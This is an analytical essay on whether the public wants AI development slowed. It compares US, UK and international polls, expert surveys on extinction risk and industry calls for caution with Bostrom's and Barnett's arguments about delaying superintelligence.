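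It is reasonable to conclude from the polls that most Americans and most Britons think AI is moving too fast, but this doesn't show that most people alive today think so. The polls are therefore limited evidence against Bostrom and Barnett, whose argument covers all eight billion living people.

People in some other countries seem to feel differently about AI than Americans do. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 80% of Chinese respondents agreed that products and services using AI excited them, and 15% disagreed. In the United States, 34% agreed and 55% disagreed. Among Chinese respondents, 62% expected AI to make their jobs better. People in most other Asian countries also worried much less than Americans, with Japan as the exception.

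Chinese people's excitement about AI products doesn't show that most of them want AI to speed up. Americans and Britons are often optimistic about AI and still want restraint. In YouGov's late-May poll, 37% of Americans expected AI to affect them personally for the better and 35% for the worse, yet nearly two-thirds thought it was advancing too quickly. In the October poll for ABC News, 50% of Americans thought AI was good for them personally, while two-thirds thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate it. Britons from ethnic minorities were much more likely than white Britons to be excited about AI (30% to 17%), but 79% of ethnic minority Britons still wanted strong regulation. A Chinese respondent could likewise enjoy using AI and want companies to develop it more slowly.

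People in poorer countries may also have more reason to want faster AI, if it would bring them medical care they now lack. Or they may doubt even more strongly than Britons that the benefits would reach them. We can't learn from surveys of trust and excitement which consideration matters more to them, so we would learn more by asking people in India or Nigeria about the pace of AI than by running another American poll.

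### Changes since 2023

In an August 2023 YouGov poll for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, 72% of American voters preferred slowing down the development of AI. In March 2026, 66% of Americans agreed in an Ipsos survey that it needed to slow down, and AP-NORC's figure six months later was 64%. This 8-point drop is weak evidence that support softened, because the pollsters offered different answers, and the first sampled voters while the others sampled adults in general. The drop is also only slightly larger than the 6-point difference between YouGov's two polls in May 2026, which were three weeks apart.

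Pew Research Center (2026) provides a better comparison because it has repeated the same question since 2021, though the wording that year was slightly different. It asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both.

| Date | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
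| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern about AI rose by 14 points in the eight months after December 2022, as ChatGPT was becoming widely known, and has hardly changed since. Pew's 2023 survey took place at almost the same time as the poll that found 72% for slowing down, so that poll seems to have been taken just after the rise in concern. If views on pace follow general concern, about as many Americans want slower AI now as in 2023, but nobody seems to have repeated the 2023 question in the same words to check.

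Other repeated questions show more movement, particularly in the past year. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who believe that AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The first and last figures are nearly the same, in line with Pew's, but Pew did not find the improvement in between. Quinnipiac found a sharper change between April 2025 and March 2026, when the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55% and the share expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%. Pew also found that the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026.

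So Americans have become more pessimistic about what AI will do, especially to jobs, but no more likely to tell Pew that they feel more concerned than excited. People who were already concerned may have found more to be concerned about. A question with only three answers can't measure that, and neither can one whose strongest answer is "too fast". The share of people who want slower AI could stay the same while their reasons and the strength of their feelings changed considerably.

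The most recent poll results don't settle whether people want slower AI, because they aren't about pace. The October 2026 poll for ABC News found that 57% of Americans thought AI was bad for society and 42% thought it was good. After the midterm elections in November, NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* cited a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% believed that technology companies had not done enough to prevent harm to society. NDTV also reported that investors expected slower AI development because the Democrats had won. Even if the investors are right, the election is poor evidence that voters wanted slower development, since the voters in Bores's poll had ranked AI last among 13 issues two months earlier.

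## What do answers of "too fast" measure?

In an AP-NORC poll, 64% of American adults said AI was developing "too fast". One person may have been thinking of chatbots in schools and another of superintelligence. Respondents did not have to weigh the deaths during a delay against a lower risk of catastrophe, as Bostrom and Barnett do, so someone could answer "too fast" without having a view on that tradeoff.

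A person can worry about AI without minding its pace. In an Associated Press story carried by the Los Angeles Times, Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old in Albuquerque, said that AI might make people lazy and weaken their personal connections, but that "the speed doesn't really bother me".

### How wording affects the answers

The AP-NORC question gave no reason for going faster or slower. The Harris and Fox News questions did, and both made caution the easier choice.

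The Harris question, as Axios describes it, was whether companies should get AI right the first time, even if that delays breakthroughs, or develop it quickly, even if they make mistakes along the way. The slow option guarantees success, which in Bostrom's model amounts to assuming that a delay removes all the risk. Under that assumption, he too would often wait. Barnett thinks a delay would remove very little risk, so he would reject the choice as stated.

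A pollster could slant the question the other way by asking whether companies should cure diseases sooner and fix problems as they arise, or make patients wait for safety research that may not work. Until someone asks both versions, we can't tell how many of the 77% who chose the slow option were responding to the words "get it right".

The Fox News question about a careful approach gave only one reason for speed, which was to stay ahead of countries like China. Few people oppose being careful, and voters who wanted faster medical research had no option that matched their view. About eight in ten voters chose the careful approach, compared with the six in ten who told Fox News a month later that the use of AI was moving too quickly.

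The age pattern also reversed, so the two questions measured different opinions. Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, reports that voters under 30 were more likely than those aged 65 and over to choose the careful approach. In January, Fox News found that the older voters were more likely to say "too quickly". The mention of China may have drawn older voters towards speed, or they may be warier of AI in daily use than of its development.

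Some pollsters combine speed with regulation in a single answer. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that nearly three-quarters of American adults supported "slow, heavily regulated" development of advanced AI. Someone who wanted heavy regulation but rapid progress could not use that answer to support regulation without also supporting slow development.

Support for drastic measures also depends on the alternative. In a poll of 1,007 likely voters for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 57% preferred banning local data centres to allowing them with no AI rules. Support for the ban fell to 38% when the alternative was data centres with safety requirements and job protections. Similarly, 63% preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation, but only 21% preferred a ban to mandatory safety standards. Some people who say "too fast" may therefore mean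 too fast for the current rules, and might accept the present pace if the rules were stricter.

### Opinions formed on the spot

Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions they have hardly thought about. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse studied Americans who had answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many switched sides between interviews, although overall opinion hardly changed. On whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business, a minority seemed to have firm opinions and everyone else seemed to answer at random. Converse concluded that much of the public had no real opinion on such issues.

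John Zaller gave a less bleak account in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that most people have many half-formed and conflicting thoughts about an issue, and answer from whichever come to mind first. Both the news and the question itself can bring some of those thoughts to mind. When YouGov first asked Americans about a pause in AI development, it began by telling them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for one because of "profound risks to society and humanity".

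People also tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out, which is called agreement bias. In an experiment by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, about 60% of Americans agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime. About 57% of other participants agreed with the reverse statement, that social conditions were more to blame.

Answers about AI seem likely to show such effects. Voters in Bores's poll ranked AI last among 13 issues, although 74% of voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll expected it to become more important politically. In the summer of 2026, 24% of American adults said they had heard little or nothing about AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

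Agreement bias may well have inflated some results. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, between 82% and 86% of voters agreed with three statements about keeping AI under control. Support for oversight was lower, between 59% and 78%, in eight questions where voters chose between two policies or said whether they supported or opposed one. The questions also differed in content, so the gap is only weak evidence of agreement bias. The same bias may have affected the Ipsos finding that 66% of Americans agreed that AI needed to slow down. But AP-NORC, Pew and YouGov offered "too fast" and "too slow" as alternatives, and hardly anyone picked "too slow".

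Guessing doesn't seem to explain the majorities either. Pew Research Center let people say they were "not sure", and 16% did, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave an opinion. Yet the two polls found almost the same share answering "too fast", and fewer people told Pew that the pace was about right or too slow. If people without an opinion had mostly been guessing "too fast", Pew's share for that answer should have been clearly lower. The comparison is imperfect, because the two polls used different panels and were seven months apart.

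The best test is to ask the same people twice. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people in early 2026 and again about four months later. The correlation between their two answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64, where 0 would mean that the first answer did not help predict the second. For views on building data centres nearby, it was 0.55. Most of Converse's correlations on policy questions were roughly between 0.3 and 0.5, but his interviews were two years apart, so opinions had longer to change. People's general attitudes to AI are much steadier than random answers would be, but the center did not repeat a question about pace.

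Many differently worded questions produce cautious answers, perhaps because people have a settled view that AI should slow down. Or, on Zaller's account, most of what comes to mind when they hear "AI" may be worrying, so almost any question brings out caution. The unease would be real in both cases, but in the second, people could be consistently uneasy without ever having weighed the benefits of a delay against its harms.

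### Why people want slower AI

Pollsters rarely ask people who say "too fast" to explain their answer. The evidence for their likely reasons comes from interviews and from separate questions about what worries them.

Jobs are one of the most common worries. Gallup found that 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years. In August 2025, 71% were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, according to Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025). But the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that only 29% of adults were worried about losing their own job or hours to AI, while 41% were not and most of the rest weren't working.

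Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the highway all day and night. A ten-year delay might let him reach retirement first. Slower development would therefore directly help with job losses by giving people time to retrain or retire. Without delaying AI, governments could also help by supporting people who lose their jobs. In Bostrom's calculation, even ten years of hardship would matter little compared with centuries of life, so fear of unemployment weakens his case mainly for people who doubt they will live that long.

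Fears about losing control of AI are a more direct challenge. Most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and even more worry that people will use them to harm others, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, based on a September 2026 poll. A smaller share fear human extinction. Fears of extinction and of AI acting on its own concern the risk of catastrophe, which can justify waiting even in Bostrom's model. Fear of misuse is different, since companies could restrict who has access to a dangerous system without stopping work on it.

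Many people also distrust the companies. Gallup found that only 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly. In a May 2026 CBS News poll, 78% thought AI companies were trying to give themselves more power, and the same share thought they were trying to replace workers. Yet 71% thought the companies were also trying to make scientific and medical advances. This distrust adds to people's doubts that the gains will reach them. If they think companies will cut corners on safety, it also gives them reason to expect a higher risk of catastrophe. A delay alone would not change who owns the technology, and taxes and public health insurance could spread the gains at any speed.

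Other worries have little to do with how long people will live. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% were concerned about the electricity that AI uses. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61% in about four months. It also found that 69% of adults expected AI to harm personal privacy and 61% expected harm to children's safety online. Governments could deal with these problems through cleaner power, rules on products and better choices about where to build data centres. Of these measures, strict building rules are the most likely to slow AI.

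An advocate of speed could therefore propose pairing rapid research with income support, privacy laws and clean power. But if a voter expects her government to enact none of these policies, slower AI could be the best protection she can realistically hope for, even though she would rather have the policies.

People who are more willing to take risks also tend to support AI development more. In the surveys behind *Support for AI Development* (2024), people rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and each additional point was associated with about 0.2 points more agreement, on average, with supporting further AI development. This fits with the role of risk aversion in Bostrom's model, but a general question about taking risks doesn't measure how much someone would value an extra century of life.

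### Putting a price on delay

People may favour slower AI partly because they expect to lose nothing by it. In 2025 David Byler, head of research at the polling firm Noble Predictive Insights, explained support for regulation by saying that for someone with an ordinary job, "you don't lose anything by regulating AI" (Mountain Media News, *Most Americans want government to regulate artificial intelligence*). According to the case for speeding up AI for people alive today, that person would lose a chance at a much longer life. A poll would be more informative about that case if its questions mentioned what people might lose.

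In a poll for the Special Competitive Studies Project, Gallup asked people whether they would keep AI safety rules even if that meant slower progress, and four-fifths said they would. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that only 9% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible at the expense of those rules, and 11% were unsure. But 79% also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

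Two other pollsters asked about losing ground to China. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most of the 2,702 registered voters in an April 2026 Change Research survey preferred stricter regulation even if it might give China the lead. In an earlier poll, America's New Majority Project asked people about the speed of AI development before and after they considered the threat of Chinese leadership. The share who wanted policies for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33%, while 50% still preferred limits. Mentioning a downside of slower development can therefore change a substantial minority of answers. Mentioning the prospect of dying before a cure arrives might change more or fewer answers than mentioning China did.

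None of these polls specifies how much people would lose from a slowdown. "More slowly" could mean a delay of a month or a decade, and someone might accept the shorter delay but not the longer one.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a choice experiment, which can measure how much weight people give to each feature of a policy. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people online in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person read about the benefits and risks of AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and compared nine pairs of imaginary regulations. A regulation could aim to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation. Governments or technology firms could write it, and it could apply nationally or internationally. The researchers combined these features at random to isolate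 the effect of each one.

People chose regulations aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than regulations aimed at innovation. This gap was about four times as large as the gap for either of the other two features. In about 43% of the pairs, both regulations had the same aim, so the aim could not affect the choice. After adjusting for those pairs, people chose safety over innovation about 60% of the time. That majority is much smaller than the four-fifths who choose caution in some polls. Part of the difference may come from inattentive participants, whose random choices pull the result towards 50%.

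The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States. It was more modest in India, and in China it was weak enough that it could be due to chance. So people in the two most populous countries, where polls on the pace of AI are lacking, may favour caution less than Americans and Britons do. But this is only indirect evidence about pace, because regulation can promote safety without slowing AI, or innovation without speeding it up.

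No survey seems to have asked people whether they would still choose slower AI if waiting meant losing medical treatment or years of life. Economic growth has received only slightly more attention. Lundgren and Tallberg mentioned growth as a benefit in their introduction to AI at work, but did not ask how much of it people would give up for slower AI.

Researchers could adapt the choice experiment to fill this gap. Respondents might choose between launching advanced AI now and waiting five years, which would halve the risk of catastrophe but leave some 300 million people to die during the wait. By varying the delay, the risk and the number of deaths, researchers could estimate how much additional life people would give up for greater safety. They could also see whether people who say "too fast" choose differently from everyone else.

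Many people already expect AI to help medicine. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI's likely effects in 13 areas, and medical research was the only one where optimists outnumbered pessimists, by 57% to 16%. *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* (Weimer, 2026) reports that 61% of Americans believed AI could alleviate suffering and unlock new possibilities. In the same poll, 65% thought AI was advancing too quickly (YouGov, 2026), so at least a quarter of Americans must hold both opinions. These people can't want slower AI simply because they overlook its benefits. But they may expect medical discoveries without expecting that a delay would deprive them, or someone they love, of a cure.

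### Using AI while wanting it slower

An advocate of speed might look at what people do rather than what they tell pollsters. OpenAI claimed 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, about one in seven people in the world. Economists call what people say they want their stated preferences, and what their choices suggest they want their revealed preferences. They often trust revealed preferences more, because people have to live with their choices but can give a pollster any answer without consequence.

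People can use chatbots and still want AI to develop more slowly, just as they can drive every day and vote for a lower speed limit. They may like the product they have and see no need for a more powerful one. Giving it up in protest would inconvenience them and have almost no effect on AI companies.

People may even use a product they wish did not exist. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues tested this with more than 1,000 college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). They first measured how much students would want to be paid to deactivate their TikTok or Instagram accounts for four weeks while other students kept theirs. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram, which suggests the students valued both products.

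The researchers then asked students about deactivating other students' accounts along with their own. On average, students would now pay $28 to have everyone leave TikTok and $10 for Instagram. They had reason to answer honestly because real money and real deactivations were at stake. Many were in a collective trap. They used the apps because leaving alone would cut them off from their friends, but they would have been happier if everyone had left.

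Some uses of AI may work the same way. A worker may use it to keep up with her colleagues, and a student because her classmates do. Other uses probably don't, since an answer to a question is just as useful if nobody else asks one. Balara reports that monthly AI users most often named research and learning (24%) or asking questions (15%) as their main purpose, while 12% named professional tasks. AI is therefore probably less of a trap than TikTok overall, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with chatbots.

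Widespread use shows that many people find today's AI worth their time, given what everyone else is doing. That is evidence against the claim that AI is worthless to them, and some reason to expect that they would find better versions useful too, but it is poor evidence that they want those versions sooner. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 63% of heavy users thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, not far below the 71% of people who had not used it in the past month. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that she regularly uses AI to create assignments, but she also wants the government to protect children from it and objects to racing ahead just because China is.

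## Do people who know more about AI want it faster?

An advocate of speed can accept that most Americans want slower AI but argue that they fear it because they know little about it, and that they would want it sooner if they understood what it could do for them. If that is right, people who know more about AI should be less likely to want it to slow down.

It is hard to decide what counts as knowing more about AI. The case for speeding it up for people alive today depends on how likely advanced AI is to kill everyone, how much longer it would let people live, and how quickly safety research reduces the danger. Nobody knows these things with any confidence. Researchers mostly measure how well people understand today's AI, or how familiar with it they feel, and someone could understand chatbots very well without knowing anything about ageing.

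### Knowledge and worry

In its March 2026 poll, Quinnipiac University asked Americans how much they felt they knew about AI. Fourteen percent said "a great deal" and 19 percent said "hardly anything". The table shows how opinions varied with self-reported knowledge.

| Opinion | A great deal | A good amount | Just some | Hardly anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat excited about AI | 44% | 44% | 37% | 12% |
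| Very concerned about AI | 50% | 39% | 35% | 31% |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 54% | 53% | 55% | 61% |
| AI will do more harm than good in health care | 47% | 45% | 40% | 49% |
| Those leading AI development do not represent my interests | 64% | 55% | 43% | 29% |

People who felt they knew a great deal about AI were more excited than people who knew hardly anything. They were also 19 percentage points more likely to be very concerned, and that difference is probably real. They were 7 points less likely to expect more harm than good in their daily lives, but only about 200 people felt they knew a great deal, so this difference could be due to chance. The last row mostly reflects uncertainty, since 69% of those who knew hardly anything said they didn't know enough to judge whose interests the developers represent.

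How much people feel they know about AI is a poor guide to what they know. People may also read about AI because they already worry about it. Tests of knowledge avoid the first problem. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) used them in most of the seven studies in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*. In one, 234 American undergraduates answered 25 questions about AI and then said how far they would let a chatbot write their assignments. The students who knew least were the most willing. The gap between the lowest and highest scores corresponded to about one point on a five-point scale, which ran from not using the chatbot to submitting its work unchanged.

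Tully and her colleagues found that people who knew less about AI were generally keener to use it. Yet all 36 executives they consulted at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about it. The researchers think that AI seems more magical to people who don't know how it works. Someone who hears that AI can predict whether a joke is funny may imagine that it has a sense of humour, while someone who knows about pattern matching is less impressed. For tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, the result reversed, and people who knew more were keener to use AI.

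In a study of 1,000 people, Tully and colleagues found that those who scored lower on knowledge of AI were more interested in using it but also more afraid of its effect on humanity. This gives some support to the case for speed, since it suggests that the best-informed people fear AI less. But the researchers didn't ask about pace, and someone who is less afraid of AI might still think it is moving too fast.

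The views of young Americans fit poorly with the claim that ignorance causes hostility to AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 64% of adults born between 1997 and 2008 said they knew a good amount or a great deal about AI, compared with 29% of baby boomers. Yet 81% of the younger group and 66% of the boomers expected AI to reduce job opportunities. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who believe AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026, even as young people adopted the technology. Over the same two years, the share of all Americans who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% to 70%.

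These figures don't show that learning about AI turned young people against it. Young people are starting their careers as employers adopt AI, which is reason enough to worry about jobs. They may also be no more likely than older people to want slower AI, since Fox News found that older voters were more likely to say the use of AI was moving too quickly.

### Estimating what an informed public would want

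Political scientists have a method for separating the effect of knowledge from the effects of age, income and other differences. Larry Bartels used it in *Uninformed Votes* (1996) to estimate how Americans would have voted if they had known more about politics. He measured how votes varied with knowledge among people who were otherwise similar, such as women of the same age, race and income. He then predicted how each person would have voted if they were as well informed as the best-informed people like them. Over six presidential elections, the average voter's probability of choosing a given candidate would have changed by about ten percentage points. Many of these changes cancelled out, but incumbent presidents would still have done almost five points worse. In *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003), Scott Althaus applied a similar method to opinions about policy.

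The Quinnipiac table allows a very rough estimate of this kind. If all Americans answered like those who feel they know a great deal about AI, the share who are very concerned about it would rise from 38% to 50%, while the share expecting more harm than good in their daily lives would barely change, from 55% to 54%. But this estimate omits the adjustment for differences such as income that makes Bartels's method useful. Richer Americans feel better informed about AI and are also much more optimistic, so income may explain some of the optimism that seems to come with knowledge. In households earning over $200,000, 52% of people expect AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, compared with 26% in households earning under $50,000.

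To estimate properly what people would want if they knew more about AI, we would need one survey that tested their knowledge of AI, recorded their circumstances and asked whether they wanted AI to develop faster or slower. Even then, we would have to assume that a person who learned more would come to agree with similar people who already know more. That assumption may be wrong if people study AI because they like it.

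### Giving people information

Researchers can avoid that assumption by informing people and seeing whether they change their minds. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of people answer questions, study balanced material, discuss it in small groups, question experts and then answer the same questions again. Stanford University and Meta ran one on AI in 2023 with about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants considered how chatbots should behave, including whether they should seem human and where they should get information. The poll therefore tested whether ordinary people can deliberate about AI, but not whether they would want it faster afterwards.

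Public debates are a weaker test, because the audience chooses to come. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people attending an event at Harvard University. Before the event, they put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 50.5% on average. AI researchers who were asked a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2%. The paper attributes much of the difference to self-selection. Learning what most researchers think could make an audience like this much less worried, but most of the public may not start out nearly so worried.

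Experiments with news headlines can involve many more people. In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed 10,800 participants headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them more throughout. However, a few headlines provide far less information than a deliberative poll, and people can be concerned about AI without wanting it slowed down.

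Respondents to the poll by America's New Majority Project were asked about pace, and their support for speed rose after they considered the threat of Chinese leadership in AI. An experimenter could replace that threat with the prospect of longer lives and also present the risk of catastrophe. If people heard only about the medical gains, their new preference would be no better informed than their old one.

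### AI researchers and the public

AI experts are much more optimistic about AI than the public. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports Pew Research Center's 2024 surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts. Pew drew the experts from authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Similarly, 47% of experts were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 11% of the public.

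Both groups nevertheless wanted more control. Among experts, 56% worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much, and about six in ten members of the public agreed. The public wasn't consistently more pessimistic than the experts. Only 33% of the public expected AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers, compared with 62% of experts. People who adopted the experts' view on that point would become more worried.

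The experts differ from the public in more than expertise. People who like AI are more likely to make a career of it, and 76% of the experts expected it to benefit them personally. The experts also disagreed with each other. Among them, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. Of those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. McClain and colleagues report no question about pace, so we can't tell from their results whether the optimists wanted faster progress.

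AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, has asked them which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the answers of 675 researchers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports the next round, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

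| Group | Slower, or "too fast" | Current pace, or "about right" | Faster, or "too slow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 35% | 27% | 38% |

This comparison is the best evidence that people who know more about AI are less likely to want it slower. The researchers were told to assume that any change in pace would affect all projects equally, so they had no reason to fear that a slowdown would let China or a careless company get ahead. That should have made them more likely to choose "slower", but they chose it only about half as often as the public chose "too fast".

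Surveys of AI researchers give only weak support to the claim that informed people would want faster AI. In 2024, 63% of researchers preferred the current pace or a slower one, and the share wanting progress to be "much slower" had risen from 5% to 9% in a year. The researchers had also chosen to work on AI. If that choice explains part of their enthusiasm, members of the public who learned as much would probably be less likely than researchers to want faster AI.

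Researchers may have become more cautious since 2024. In October 2026, nearly 40% of 103 AI researchers told the news site Cybernews that development of the most advanced systems should slow down, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. With so few respondents, that figure could easily be several points too high or too low. Almost half (48.5%) expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, so some of those who wanted a slowdown may have been optimists. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey, perhaps the same one, in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping.

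### How dangerous experts think AI is

AI Impacts also asks researchers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In December 2024 the median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the average was about 18%. Portfolio reports that about a quarter of researchers put the chance at 25% or more.

Even in Bostrom's model, whether a 10% risk justifies waiting depends on the death rate. In the example where safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, Bostrom's death rate makes waiting worthwhile only if the risk is above about 19%, so people facing a 10% risk should launch at once. With the world's actual death rate, the threshold is about 6%, so they should wait about four and a half years. The researchers' 10% estimate is only roughly comparable to the risk in the model, because it covers the danger from all future AI, including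 outcomes in which people survive but lose power.

The 10% figure is open to doubt. Only about a tenth of the nearly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts invited replied. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 round because he thought many of its questions assumed the perspective of people who expect disaster. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes how a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their worries. Only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible, since a researcher may give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about disinformation, which she sees every day.

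Other experts give different figures. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that an earlier forecasting tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity this century at about 3%. At 3%, people in the example should launch at once with either death rate. But when the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet surveyed 50 Nordic researchers and experts, three mathematics professors put the chance of extinction or permanent loss of control by 2050 between 60% and 80%. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that others called the evidence very weak, and some thought nobody knew enough to give a number. A member of the public who consulted the experts would therefore find support for both haste and a long delay.

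### Calls to slow down from inside the industry

The people who build the most advanced AI can see systems that outside researchers can't, and in September 2026 many of them called for caution. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI behave as intended, publicly put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier".

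Some of their employers agreed. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman of OpenAI supported him. Amodei, who knows a great deal about AI, took this position even though he expects enormous medical gains from it. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten.

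Other insiders disagreed with Amodei. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and puts the risk of extinction at about 50%, thought Amodei had asked for too little, because companies could stop without waiting for their rivals. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued by contrast that the risk of an AI takeover is overblown. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), he says the biggest danger is that a few organisations will control AI and, through it, the information people receive.

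LeCun's worry is one reason to question the companies' motives, since rules that slow everyone down may be easier for Anthropic and OpenAI to bear than for smaller competitors. Warnings about a product's power can also advertise it. Google DeepMind pays Mary Phuong, and she invited viewers to be suspicious of her for that reason. But employees who own shares usually gain when their company grows quickly, so many of those calling for a slowdown were arguing against their financial interests. Advocates of speed have interests too. Barnett, for example, co-founded Mechanize, which aims to automate work.

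Self-selection is a bigger problem than money. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, interviewed Phuong and Irving as part of a series. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found its interviewees through personal contacts, and that a disproportionate number worked on safety. People often take such jobs because they already think AI is dangerous. The open letter has a similar limitation, since AI companies employ many thousands of people and we don't know how many read it and disagreed.

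The insiders' warnings are therefore poor evidence of what most people in the industry want, but better evidence that wanting slower AI doesn't depend on ignorance of the technology. Insiders also know more than the public about whether companies can control their systems, which bears directly on the risk of catastrophe in Bostrom's calculation, but they have no special knowledge of how much risk other people would accept for a longer life.

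## Do those with the most to gain want AI sooner?

Bostrom argues that, other things equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should want superintelligence sooner than people who are healthy and comfortable. The old and the sick may die before a later launch, so they have reason to accept more risk for a chance at a longer life. People whose lives are going badly have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds. If people's wishes followed these interests, older and poorer people would be less likely to tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast.

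### Three people and one launch date

In Bostrom's basic model, everyone has 40 years left to live without AI. We can apply his threshold formula to people with other life expectancies by changing the death rate. For the table, we again assume that safety work cuts the catastrophe risk by a tenth each year and that people care only about their expected years of life.

| Expected years left | Yearly death rate | Launch is worthwhile once the risk falls to | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% |
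|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.7% | 13% | 4 years | 12.7 years |
| 40 | 2.5% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 10 | 10% | 48% | none | 4 months |

These figures assume that a person's chance of dying stays the same every year, which is unrealistic for young people. A healthy 25-year-old in a rich country may have 60 years left, but her chance of dying this year is about 0.07%, not the 1.7% that a constant rate implies. She loses almost nothing by waiting while she is young. If her death rate doubles every eight years, as adult death rates roughly do, a starting risk of 20% justifies a wait of about twenty years instead of four. On the same assumption, someone with ten years left has about a 5% chance of dying this year, and her threshold falls from 48% to about 32%. Realistic death rates give both people reason to wait longer, but they also widen the gap between them.

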